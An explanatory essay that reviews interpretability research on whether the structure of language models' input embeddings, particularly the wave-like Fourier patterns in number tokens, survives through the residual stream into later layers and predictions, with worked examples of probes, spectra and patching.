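# Whether the structure of input embeddings survives in a language model's later layers and predictions

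## How a token's vector becomes a prediction, and what "carrying over" can mean

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a punctuation mark or, in many models, a whole number up to some limit. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, has a single token for each number from 0 to 361, and Llama 3.1 8B has one for each number from 0 to 999, according to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025).

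The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, because it can't calculate with tokens directly. The vectors come from the embedding table, which has one row per token. A token's row is its input embedding. The rows are learned during training, and after that the row for "93" is the same in every sentence.

In many models, the embedding table's rows for the numbers, taken in order, form regular, wave-like patterns. Anyone can see them by downloading an open model and plotting the rows, without running the model. But the table only provides the input to the first of several dozen layers, and every layer changes the vector. This raises the questions of how much of the table's structure survives into the later layers and the prediction, and how much we can learn from the table alone about what a model computes with numbers. Both answers depend on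 what "survives" means, and it can mean at least four different things.

### From the table to the prediction

The running example in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is the prompt "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:". The model, GPT-2-XL, looks up a row of its embedding matrix for each token in the prompt, and each row then passes through 48 layers, also called blocks. In each block, attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and then a feed-forward network, or MLP, works on each position separately. Each computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position rather than replacing the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream.

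After the last block, the model multiplies the vector by a second matrix, called the output table or unembedding. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a final function turns the scores into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "108" has the highest probability.

Write $e$ for the input embedding, $a^{(\ell)}$ and $m^{(\ell)}$ for what attention and the MLP add in block $\ell$, and $L$ for the number of blocks. The vector that meets the output table is then

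$$h^{(L)} = e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)} \right).$$

This view of the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, comes mainly from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each part of a block processes it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defends the omission on the grounds that, for any one input, layer normalisation is close to a fixed linear map and a single scaling factor, which reweights the terms of the sum without mixing them.

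Some newer designs do not follow this formula. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) describes models in which each part of a block receives a learned, weighted mixture of the embedding and all earlier outputs instead of a running total. The models in the two studies of addition above use the plain sum.

Some models use the transposed embedding table as their output table, so the same row represents a token in the input and scores it as a prediction. These models have *tied* tables, while models with two separate matrices have *untied* tables. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2 and Gemma as tied and Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 as untied. The choice often depends on model size. Qwen3 models are tied up to 4 billion parameters and untied from 8 billion, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists the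 small Llama 3.2 models as tied. Tying affects what a pattern in the embedding table is evidence of, because a tied table also scores predictions and the pattern may be there for that purpose.

### Why a place in the sum settles little

The embedding $e$ stays in the formula at full strength however many blocks follow, but each position in the text has its own residual stream, so $e$ is the embedding of the token at that position only. In an addition problem like 15 + 93, the prediction "108" comes from the last position, where the token is a colon, so $e$ is the colon's embedding. The embeddings of "15" and "93" are terms in the sums at two other positions. They can affect the answer only through attention, which multiplies the vectors at those positions by its own matrices before adding the result to the last position.

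At the number's own position the embedding may not last either. Elhage and colleagues put it as a rule with an exception: once something is in the stream it stays there, unless a later layer deletes it by adding its negative. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, caught a four-layer model doing this. They followed the output $b$ of one attention head (attention consists of several heads working in parallel) through the stream $a$ with the ratio

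$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

which is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when nothing of it is left. The ratio stood near 1 until the third block, where six of the eight heads added vectors pointing the opposite way and took out about 90.7% of it. When the researchers hid the first head's output from those six, the ratio after that block's attention step was 0.91, against 0.12 in the normal run, so the removal was a response to what the first head had added. This is one head in one small model, and it concerns a head's output and not an embedding. Still, nothing in the arithmetic protects $e$ any better.

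Later updates can also outweigh the embedding. If $e$ is (1, 0) and the updates add up to (3, 40), the final vector is (4, 40), and the embedding is a small part of it. Whether that matters depends on which directions the next matrix reads. A matrix that reads only the second coordinate receives nothing from $e$, while one that reads only the first receives 4, of which $e$ supplied 1. If no block had added anything to the first coordinate, the second matrix would receive only what $e$ supplied, however large the rest of the vector had grown. Luo and colleagues describe the general problem that an early feature may still be in the running total, but a later layer cannot read it separately.

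One route takes $e$ to the scores unchanged, directly from the embedding table to the output table. Elhage and colleagues analyze this route by considering a transformer with no blocks. Such a model predicts from the current token alone, so the best it can learn is which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". For "93", the direct route can carry a tendency for certain words to come after 93, but no information about 15.

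### Four senses of "carrying over"

The presence of a term in the sum is therefore the wrong thing to ask about. Four better-defined things can carry over from the table to a later vector:

- The information is still *decodable*: from the later vector, someone could work out which number the token was.
- The *arrangement* is the same: the distances and angles among the vectors for different numbers are what they were in the table.
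- The *code* is the same: a decoder built for the table works on the later vectors without any change.
- The model makes *causal use* of it: alter that structure, and the prediction alters.

Two-dimensional vectors are enough to distinguish these. Suppose token A has the vector (1, 0), token B has (0, 1), and the decoder outputs "A" if the first coordinate is larger and "B" otherwise.

Suppose a layer rotates every vector by 90 degrees, moving A to (0, 1) and B to (−1, 0). The distance and angle between them are unchanged, so the arrangement is intact, but the decoder now outputs "B" for both. A new decoder would separate them perfectly, so the information also survives, and only the code that the original decoder reads is lost. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating every matrix that touches the residual stream together would leave the model's behavior unchanged, which is why no single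 coordinate of the stream has a meaning of its own. But if only the vectors between two layers of a finished model are rotated, the later weights stay fixed and may not fit the new code.

Lopardo and colleagues measured something close to this between the two separate tables of an untied model, OLMo-1B. They compared each token's embedding with its row in the output table and found a mean cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle) of 0.012, so the tables look unrelated when compared directly. The figure rose to 0.440 after the best single rotation of one table onto the other, and to 0.574 after the best linear map. A fitted rotation in so many dimensions will improve the match between almost any two tables, but this is unlikely to explain all of the rise. The two tables seem to share some of the tokens' positions relative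 to one another, even though they represent the same token with almost unrelated directions.

Adding (10, 10) to both of the original, unrotated vectors turns A into (11, 10) and B into (10, 11). Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 220/221, or about 0.995, so by this measure the two tokens are nearly identical. Yet the difference between them is still (1, −1), and the old decoder still gets both right. Subtracting the average vector before comparing them removes the effect. High cosine similarity among a late layer's vectors is therefore poor evidence that the layer has lost the distinctions between tokens, because it may only have added the same large vector to all of them.

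Information can also survive when the arrangement doesn't. For example, a layer might move the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 from the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line to the points 2, 0, 3 and 1. Each number still has its own point, so a lookup table recovers it without error. But consecutive numbers are no longer next to each other, and the best straight-line formula for predicting a number from its point now gives 1.5 every time.

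Structure can carry over without having any causal effect on the prediction. For example, the final vectors might store a number in their first coordinate, keeping the original order and encoding, while the output table uses only the second coordinate.

Real networks do this as well. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image model to count shapes. By the middle layers, a simple decoder could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the position that feeds the model's answer, but swapping in the vector from an image with a different count didn't change the answer until the last layers. At the positions of the shapes themselves, a decoder could read little from the middle-layer vectors, yet swapping them flipped the answer. In the last layers, the count was easy to read from those positions, but swapping their vectors had no effect. The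 task is small and artificial, and it uses images rather than text, but the result rules out any general inference from "a decoder can read it" to "the model uses it", or the reverse.

### The tools and what each one tests

A *probe* is a small decoder that researchers train to predict some property, such as a number's value, from a model's vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) surveys the method and its limits. A probe tests decodability, so its success shows that the information is present. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe's failure is weaker evidence, since a different kind of probe might have found the information, as the lookup list did where the straight line failed. Researchers can also use a probe to test for a common code by training it on one layer's vectors and running it, unchanged, on another's.

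*Principal component analysis* finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so one can plot vectors with thousands of dimensions in two or three. The plot shows the most prominent part of their arrangement. A feature that accounts for little of the total variation will not appear in the plot, even though the model may rely on it.

The *Fourier spectrum* is the tool made for repeating patterns. Take the vectors $v_0, v_1, \ldots, v_{N-1}$ for the first $N$ numbers in order and compute, for each whole number $k$,

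$$F_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} v_n \, e^{-2\pi i k n / N}.$$

The length of $F_k$ is the strength of the pattern that repeats every $N/k$ numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose $N = 360$ because 360 has many divisors, so a pattern with period 10, for example, gives a clean spike at exactly $k = 36$. Rotating all the vectors changes none of these lengths, and adding the same vector to all of them changes only $F_0$. A spike that persists from the embedding table to a later layer is therefore evidence that the arrangement carried over, but it cannot show that the code is the same. Even the evidence about the arrangement is limited, because quite different arrangements can have the same spectrum.

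*Similarity analysis* compares two sets of vectors, say the embeddings of a thousand tokens and the vectors for the same tokens ten layers later. A common method is to measure how similar each pair of tokens is within each set, then check how well the two lists of similarities agree. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works roughly this way. Such measures are designed to ignore rotation, so they also test the arrangement of the vectors. Some also ignore any linear stretching, which makes a high score easier to get and less informative.

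The *logit lens* applies the output table directly to the vector from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining blocks. This tests whether the vector is already in the code that the output table reads, and often it is not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that for two families of models the lens gave no plausible continuation in many layers, and often just returned the input token. The paper's tuned lens first applies a linear correction fitted for each layer, so it tests whether a prediction can be decoded from the vector even when the vector is in a different code. A correction fitted at one layer usually worked at neighbouring layers with only a small loss.

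Researchers also apply the output table to a single component's output, to see which tokens' scores that component raises. This can mislead, as it did with the erased head of Janiak and colleagues. By this measure, the head strongly raised the score of "bottom" after "either on the top or on the", and it still did so when the researchers fed it unrelated text, because later heads cancel most of its output. A wrong top token can mislead too. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the example of a model that always picks the first of two options, although the score of the second is enough to determine the right answer every time.

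None of these tools tests whether the model uses a structure to produce its output. To test that, researchers have to intervene in the model's computation. In *activation patching*, they save an internal vector from one run, substitute it for the corresponding vector in another, and see whether the output moves towards that of the first run. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum $a + b$ and then on a second sum with a different first number. They inserted the vector for $a$ from the first run into the second and measured how far the score for the first sum's answer rose. They also inserted a reconstruction of that vector made from a few waves and a straight line, to test whether this structure is enough to move the answer.

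The reverse experiment removes a structure, as Zhou and colleagues did when they filtered chosen frequencies from the outputs of attention and MLPs. The two experiments can give different results. Barez and colleagues note that models often hold the same information in several places, so removing one copy may do no harm even though the model normally uses it. Choosing a good probe does not make the experiment unnecessary. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took apart a probe for true and false statements in a language model and found that the features that best matched the probe's direction were often not the ones that changed the model's behaviour when removed.

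## How far token embeddings in general survive through the layers

Most measurements of what happens to embeddings in later layers use ordinary words rather than numbers. The results depend heavily on what counts as surviving. A token's identity often lasts to the final layer even though little of its embedding does, and a long enough prompt can arrange the representations of familiar words in a way unrelated to their usual meanings.

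### The embedding's share of the final vector

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, took apart the vectors of BERT, a 12-layer model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides of them. They wrote the final vector at each position as a sum of four terms,

$$h^{(L)} = i + a + m + c,$$

where $i$ comes from the input, $a$ from all the attention steps, $m$ from all the MLPs and $c$ from constant offsets that the model learned in training.

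The input term includes vectors for the token's position and text segment as well as the token's embedding. Its size also changes through the layers, because BERT applies layer normalisation to the residual stream itself after each of its 24 attention and MLP steps. Each time, the model divides the whole vector by the standard deviation of its coordinates and multiplies it by learned factors, so the input term shrinks or grows along with everything else. GPT-J and Llama normalise only the copy of the stream that goes into each step and don't rescale the stream itself, so BERT's percentages don't apply directly to them.

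To measure a term's share, Mickus and colleagues used

$$\mu(h, i) = \frac{h \cdot i}{\lVert h \rVert^2},$$

which has the convenient property that the four shares add up to 1. They ran about 900,000 tokens of European Parliament proceedings through BERT. The input term dominated at first, then fell quickly, and by the last layer its share was 0.045. The MLPs supplied 0.4 or more in most layers, while attention never averaged above 0.3. The constant offsets made up as much as 23% of the final vector.

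The same study contains a removal test, although Mickus and colleagues didn't present it as one. They selected 15% of the tokens, replaced most of them with a placeholder, and checked how often BERT's own output matrix recovered the original word from different combinations of the four terms. Accuracy was 57.33% with all four terms and 57.17% without the input term, so the predictions hardly depended on that term.

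This result covers only the direct route from the embedding to the scores. The embeddings had already shaped everything that attention and the MLPs added, and removing $i$ at the end doesn't undo that. The test is also biased towards a low figure, because most of the selected positions had the placeholder as input, and its embedding has no information about the missing word.

### Why the token is still identifiable

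Even with a share of only 4.5%, a token can usually still be identified, as Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) had already shown in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They passed 408 examples (21,723 tokens) from a collection of paraphrases through the same version of BERT. For each layer, they trained a linear map from that layer's vectors back to the input vectors, then picked the input vector from the same example that was closest to the map's output. At the last layer, this identified 93% of the tokens correctly.

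The test is easier than it sounds because the decoder only had to choose among the tokens in one example, 58 on average, rather than the whole vocabulary. The input vectors also include position, which could help the decoder. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains much, because earlier work had found that BERT discards most positional information after layer 3, while tokens remained identifiable through the last layer.

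They also measured how strongly each input token influences a later vector. If $x_i$ is the input at position $i$ and $h_j$ the later vector at position $j$, the influence of $i$ on $j$ is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial h_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_j / \partial x_k \rVert}.$$

To measure a token's influence on a later vector, one nudges each input slightly and compares how far the vector moves. The median influence of a token on the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had more influence than the position's own token in 30% of cases, yet the decoder misidentified fewer than 30% of tokens.

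The token contributes little by both measures but is still easy to identify, partly because a small component can be very distinctive in a space with many dimensions. Suppose the final vector consists of the input term plus updates at right angles to it. A share of 0.045 then means a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{0.045}$, or about 0.21, between the final vector and its own input term. Two unrelated random vectors in BERT's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, of zero. The right candidate would therefore score about six times as high as a typical chance match and would be easy to pick out from 57 others.

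Brunner and colleagues presumably needed the linear map because real embeddings aren't random and real updates aren't at right angles to them. Without the map, looking up the nearest input embedding worked well up to layer 4 and then got steadily worse. A trained map can ignore the directions that all tokens share and amplify the ones that separate them.

The updates also help explain the 93%, because they depend on the token. An MLP adds something different to the vector for "apple" than to the vector for "bird", and this difference could identify the token even if a later layer had deleted the embedding. The 93% therefore describes the whole vector, and doesn't show that the decoder reads the embedding.

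Some evidence suggests, though, that the leftover input term can be decoded on its own. When Mickus and colleagues trained a new decoder on that term alone, it predicted the target word 15.06% of the time. Their test left 10% of the selected tokens unchanged and replaced 80% with placeholders, and "the" was the right answer for about 6% of the targets. A decoder that could read the input perfectly would get the unchanged tokens right and could guess "the" for every placeholder, for a total accuracy of about 14.8%. The trained decoder did about as well, so the shrunken term seems to have lost very little information about the input.

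### Tokens that the early layers erase

A token's identity doesn't always survive through the layers. Models often split a word into pieces that mean nothing on their own. For example, Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b at every stage from the embedding to the final vector. Each probe predicted either the token at its own position or a neighbouring token, choosing from the model's full vocabulary of 32,000 or 128,000 tokens.

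At most positions, the probes behaved much as the BERT results suggest. But at the last piece of a multi-token word or name, their accuracy on both the current token and the preceding ones dropped sharply within the early layers. Feucht and colleagues found this drop for the names in 5,063 factual prompts and for about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia. Earlier pieces of a name, such as "Star" in "Star Wars", did not show it. They propose that the early layers gather the pieces at the last position and overwrite them with a representation of the whole word or name.

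It is less certain that the information is gone. The probes were trained on random text, so their failure at last pieces shows only that a decoder that works elsewhere doesn't work there. A probe trained only on last pieces might do better, although Feucht and colleagues report that imbalances in the training data don't seem to explain the drop. Erasure is also an unreliable sign that a model treats a sequence as one word. Of the sequences with this pattern that Feucht and colleagues found in Wikipedia articles, 44.9% were multi-token words or names for Llama-2-7b. For Llama-3-8b only 5% were, though the rest included stock phrases and bits of code.

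### Whether one decoder works at every layer

Brunner and colleagues tested whether the layers share a common code by training their linear map on one layer and applying it to the others. A map trained on layer 1 got worse quickly at higher layers, scoring below 70% at layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 scored 94% there and higher on nearly every earlier layer.

A likely reason is that a decoder for layer 1 can use any direction that separates tokens there, including many that later layers overwrite. A decoder for layer 12 can use only directions that are still intact at the end, and most of those were present from the start. If this is right, BERT keeps part of the original token encoding through all its layers and overwrites the rest. The last layer is a partial exception, since a map trained on layer 11 also did noticeably worse on layer 12.

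BERT's own output matrix can also serve as a decoder. Even though BERT uses the same table for its input embeddings and its output matrix, when Mickus and colleagues applied that matrix to the input term alone, it found the target word 3.08% of the time, against 15.06% for the decoder they trained. The gap was far larger for the MLP term, at 1.36% against 53.77%. The output matrix depends on having the terms together, especially the MLP term and the constant offsets, and decodes poorly when one of them is missing.

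### What happens to the arrangement

The structure that later layers could preserve differs between models. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) computed the cosine similarity between all pairs of rows in the embedding tables of dozens of open models. In one group, mostly models with longer vectors, nearly all pairs were close to perpendicular, and the exceptions were related tokens such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". In the other group, the average similarity was well above zero, typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all the models in that group had tied tables, but tying doesn't account for every case.

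Guha hypothesizes that the near-right angles in the first group extend to the directions that later layers use, because embeddings and later vectors occupy the same space. The paper measures only the embedding table, so it doesn't test this. Even if the hypothesis is true, it would be weak evidence that the embeddings' structure survives. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles anyway, so two layers could both have this property without placing "cat" in a similar position relative to "dog".

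The running vectors are spread very differently. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) collected about 500,000 vectors per model from transformers such as Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B, and found that a single direction accounted for a disproportionate share of their variation. That direction did not hold more of the factual information they probed for. Given this spread, we shouldn't expect similarities between tokens in the embedding table to reappear unchanged in the middle of the model. The finding doesn't refute Guha, though, because a running vector mixes many features and the hypothesis is about the features' separate directions.

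Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, follow vectors from the embedding through the layers of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5. In GPT-2, they report cosine similarities between neighbouring layers of 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the model, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter. This would put the fastest change right after the embedding. But similarity between neighbouring layers is a poor guide to similarity to the embedding, since two steps with a cosine of 0.8 each could return a vector to where it began or leave it with a cosine of only 0.28 to its starting point. Most of the vectors are also averages over whole prompts, and one figure's caption describes a result as coming from "mock data", so I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers.

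The most detailed record is in Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), which uses Gemma 2 27B to repeat a study that Sofroniew and colleagues ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell used Claude to write 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of 171 emotions without naming it, and ran them through Gemma. For each layer, Hollowell averaged Gemma's vectors over all the stories about an emotion, from the 50th token onward, and subtracted the average for all emotions. Hollowell then removed directions that also vary a lot in neutral text.

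This gives each layer a grid of cosine similarities between the 171 emotions. Hollowell compared each layer's grid with the one at layer 31, about two thirds of the way through the model, and counted how many of each emotion's ten nearest neighbours were the same. For a baseline with no layers, Hollowell repeated the procedure using each token's row in the embedding table in place of its vector.

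| Stage in Gemma 2 27B | Similarity to layer 31's grid | Nearest ten shared with layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 0.882 | – |
| Layers 0–11 | 0.887 | 6.9 |
| Layers 12–21 | 0.898 | 7.1 |
| Layers 22–26 | 0.978 | 8.8 |
| Layers 27–34 | 0.999 | 9.8 |
| Layers 35–40 | 0.998 | 9.6 |
| Layers 41–45 | 0.949 | 8.5 |

Layer 0 here means the output of the first block. Hollowell concludes that the first twenty or so layers preserve structure already present in the embedding table, and that the model reorganises it somewhat around layers 22 to 26. Hollowell attributes the dip at the end mainly to rescaling near the output.

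That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't quite establish it. The embedding grid and the early layers' grids are each about 0.88 similar to layer 31's, but nobody compared the embedding grid with the early layers' grids directly, and their similarity could be as low as about 0.56. The emotion vectors are also averages over stories, not vectors for individual tokens. Stories about fear use different words from stories about joy, so their average embeddings differ even if no individual token's position survives into the next layer.

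Some of the structure was missing from the embedding table. Hollowell compared the two main directions in each arrangement with human ratings of how pleasant and how agitated each emotion is. The correlation for pleasantness was already 0.48 in the embeddings and rose to 0.72 at layer 31. The correlation for agitation rose from 0.18 to 0.67, so most of that distinction must have come from the layers.

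In the same experiment, Hollowell applied Gemma's output table to the emotion vectors and looked up the rank of each emotion's own word among the 256,000 tokens. The median rank was around 20,000 up to layer 22, then improved to about 5,400 at layer 23. The emotion vectors were therefore in roughly their later arrangement long before the output table could be used to identify them. The stories avoid the emotion words, which probably makes the early ranks worse.

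Many studies of representational geometry can't show how far token embeddings survive because they leave out the embedding output and the last layer. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave Llama and Qwen models a task in which made-up words like "baf" and "teq" each require a response of left or right, and the rule reverses without warning. They excluded both ends of the model to limit the direct influence of fixed token vectors and output demands. The lower remaining layers already encoded which word the model had seen, and the higher ones encoded more about which rule was in force. The exclusion makes sense for studying inference, but a test of survival has to compare later layers with the original embeddings.

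### When the prompt gives words a new arrangement

These measurements could all be consistent with the embedding table fixing the broad layout and later layers adjusting it. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt can override that layout. They placed unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a square grid. The prompt listed the words along a long walk across the grid, in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid, without explaining the sequence. Llama-3.1-8B had to continue the walk by predicting a neighbour of the current word.

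With a short prompt, the vectors reflected the words' usual meanings. As the prompt got longer, they reorganised fairly suddenly, until a plot of the two main directions at layer 26 showed the grid. Park and colleagues also arranged words in a ring. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were still relatively close together, as their meanings would suggest. By about layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions in the ring. Each word's input embedding is the same in every prompt, so the change must come from what the blocks added.

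To measure this without relying on plots, they used the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if two words are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It would also be low if all the words collapsed to a single point, but the plots rule that out, and the result held, with more noise, after the researchers standardised the vectors. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply. In a preliminary intervention, changing the vectors along the main directions also affected how well the model chose valid neighbours, which suggests that it uses the new arrangement at least for this task.

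*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduced the rearrangement of token representations in context in three Gemma 3 models and one OLMo 2 model, but found that the models often could not use it flexibly. For some combinations of model and layout, the new arrangement formed early in the prompt and then deteriorated as the prompt continued.

The result was different for words that already have a strong order. Earlier work had found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, so Park and colleagues shuffled the days into a new ring and ran the same experiment. At layer 21, the original circle was still there in the two directions with the most variation. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth, so a plot of only the first two would have missed it. The model followed the new order anyway when the prompt was long enough.

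Park and colleagues compared the ring created by the prompt with the established weekday circle inside the model, not with the rows of the embedding table, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the circle came from the table or from the early layers. But the experiment shows that a prompt can add a competing arrangement without displacing an established one. The order of numbers is at least as well established as that of the weekdays, so numbers probably behave more like weekdays than like words such as "apple" and "orange".

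## The regular patterns in the embeddings of numbers

Unlike most words, numbers have a natural order. Researchers can therefore arrange an embedding table's rows for 0, 1, 2 and so on in sequence and look for repeating patterns.

### How the Fourier transform finds a repeating pattern

A made-up table with eight numbers and three columns is small enough to work through by hand.

| Number | Column A | Column B | Column C |
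|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 7 | −1 | 0 | 1.75 |

Column A separates even numbers from odd ones, column B repeats every four numbers, and column C grows steadily.

We apply the earlier formula for $F_k$ to one column at a time, multiplying the entry for each number $n$ by $e^{-2\pi i k n/8}$ and adding up the eight products. At $k = 4$ the multipliers are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. They match column A, so every product is 1 and the sum is 8. Column B gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. At $k = 2$ the multipliers are 1, $-i$, −1, $i$ and then the same four again. Column B gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the terms of column A cancel to 0.

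The last step combines the columns. For each $k$, we square the sizes of the three sums, add the squares and take the square root. The result is the norm, or length, of $F_k$.

| $k$ | Period | A | B | C | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 0 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 8.06 |

(The values for $k$ = 5, 6 and 7 mirror those for 3, 2 and 1, and $k$ = 0 only reflects the columns' averages.)

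The spectrum has peaks at periods 4 and 2, as it should. Column C doesn't repeat, but it adds something at every frequency, most of all at the lowest. So high values at the low frequencies of a real spectrum may only mean that the vectors change gradually as the numbers grow. Shuffling the rows would generally remove the peaks, even though the table would still contain the same vectors.

### The spikes in real tables

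Zhou and colleagues took the Fourier transform of GPT-2-XL's input embeddings for the numbers 0 to 520 and found spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. They stopped at 520 because it was the largest number they could use as a single token.

A wave with a period of 2.5 completes four cycles in ten numbers, so it also repeats every ten. Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit is a constant plus waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. The four spikes are therefore what we would expect from an embedding table that reflects decimal notation in some way, and the model needn't have learned each one separately.

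They also don't show that the table distinguishes all ten last digits. Over the numbers 0 to 999, a column that contains 1 for every multiple of ten and 0 for every other number would produce equally strong spikes at all five periods, but it wouldn't separate numbers ending in 3 from numbers ending in 7. Real tables may contain something similar, because when Zhou and colleagues sorted GPT-2's number vectors into ten clusters, the clusters reflected the numbers' size and whether they were multiples of ten.

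The spikes in the published spectrum for GPT-2-XL seem to come from pre-training on ordinary text, even though Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned that copy of the model on addition problems. They found similar spikes in the embedding tables of other pre-trained models, and when they trained GPT-2-XL on the addition problems from scratch, its table had no high-frequency spikes.

The pattern is also very common. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same analysis on the numbers 0 to 999, dividing each spectrum by its median to make different tables comparable. They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-2, Llama 3, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. The same spikes appeared in Mamba, which isn't a transformer, and in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector with no layers above it. Even a list of how often each number occurs in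 the training text has them, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. A spike is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about arithmetic, and Fu and colleagues show that it doesn't guarantee usable information.

DeepSeek-V3's input table has these spikes too, although it is untied and so isn't used to score predictions. This suggests that the spikes in GPT-2's tied table don't exist only because they help with scoring.

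### A probe for numbers it has never seen

A spectrum describes all the rows together, so it can't show whether the row for 437 is enough on its own to identify the number. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, using models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. These models all have a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999.

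Having only one vector per number makes the test harder to design. An ordinary classifier keeps a separate set of weights for each possible answer and learns them from many examples of that answer, but the embedding table contains only one example of 42. If the classifier trains on that example, it may answer correctly just by memorizing it. If it doesn't, it has no example from which to learn its weights for 42. A fair test therefore has to hold some numbers out of training and use a probe that can still give the right answer for them.

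Kadlčík and colleagues tried four such probes. Two of them calculate a value directly from the embedding $x$ and round it to the nearest whole number:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = a^\top x + b, \qquad f_{\text{log}}(x) = \exp(a^\top x + b) - 1.$$

The linear probe suits a table in which numbers are evenly spaced along some direction. The logarithmic probe suits one in which larger numbers are closer together, so that 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. Subtracting 1 allows the probe to output 0.

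The other two probes give every candidate number a score and choose the highest. Each begins with a fixed code $c_n$ for every number $n$, which the researchers write down in advance, and calculates

$$\text{score}_n(x) = (W_{\text{out}}\, c_n)^\top (W_{\text{in}}\, x).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ compresses the embedding to 100 dimensions, and $W_{\text{out}}$ converts the code $c_n$ into the same 100 dimensions, so the score is high when the two results match. For the binary probe, $c_n$ contains the binary digits of $n$, which are 101010 for 42. For the sinusoidal probe, it contains the values of many sine and cosine waves at the point $n$. Training adjusts only the two matrices, which all the numbers share. If the probe learns how the codes for 41, 43 and hundreds of other numbers correspond to their embeddings, it can use the code for 42 to predict what the embedding of 42 should look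 like.

The binary probe differs from the sinusoidal one only in its fixed code, which makes it a useful comparison. Binary digits also repeat, but with periods of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and only period 2 matches a spike in real tables.

The researchers split the 1,000 numbers into 20 groups of 50. They trained each probe on 19 groups, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every number had been tested once. During training, the two scoring probes chose only among the training numbers. Otherwise, the held-out numbers would have been wrong answers in every training example, and the probes would have learned to avoid them. During testing, the probes chose among all 1,000 numbers, so a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time.

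The sinusoidal probe consistently did better than the other three, and its accuracy was nearly perfect for most of the models. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, an accuracy of 99.6%. The clear exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embedding table lacks the regular pattern.

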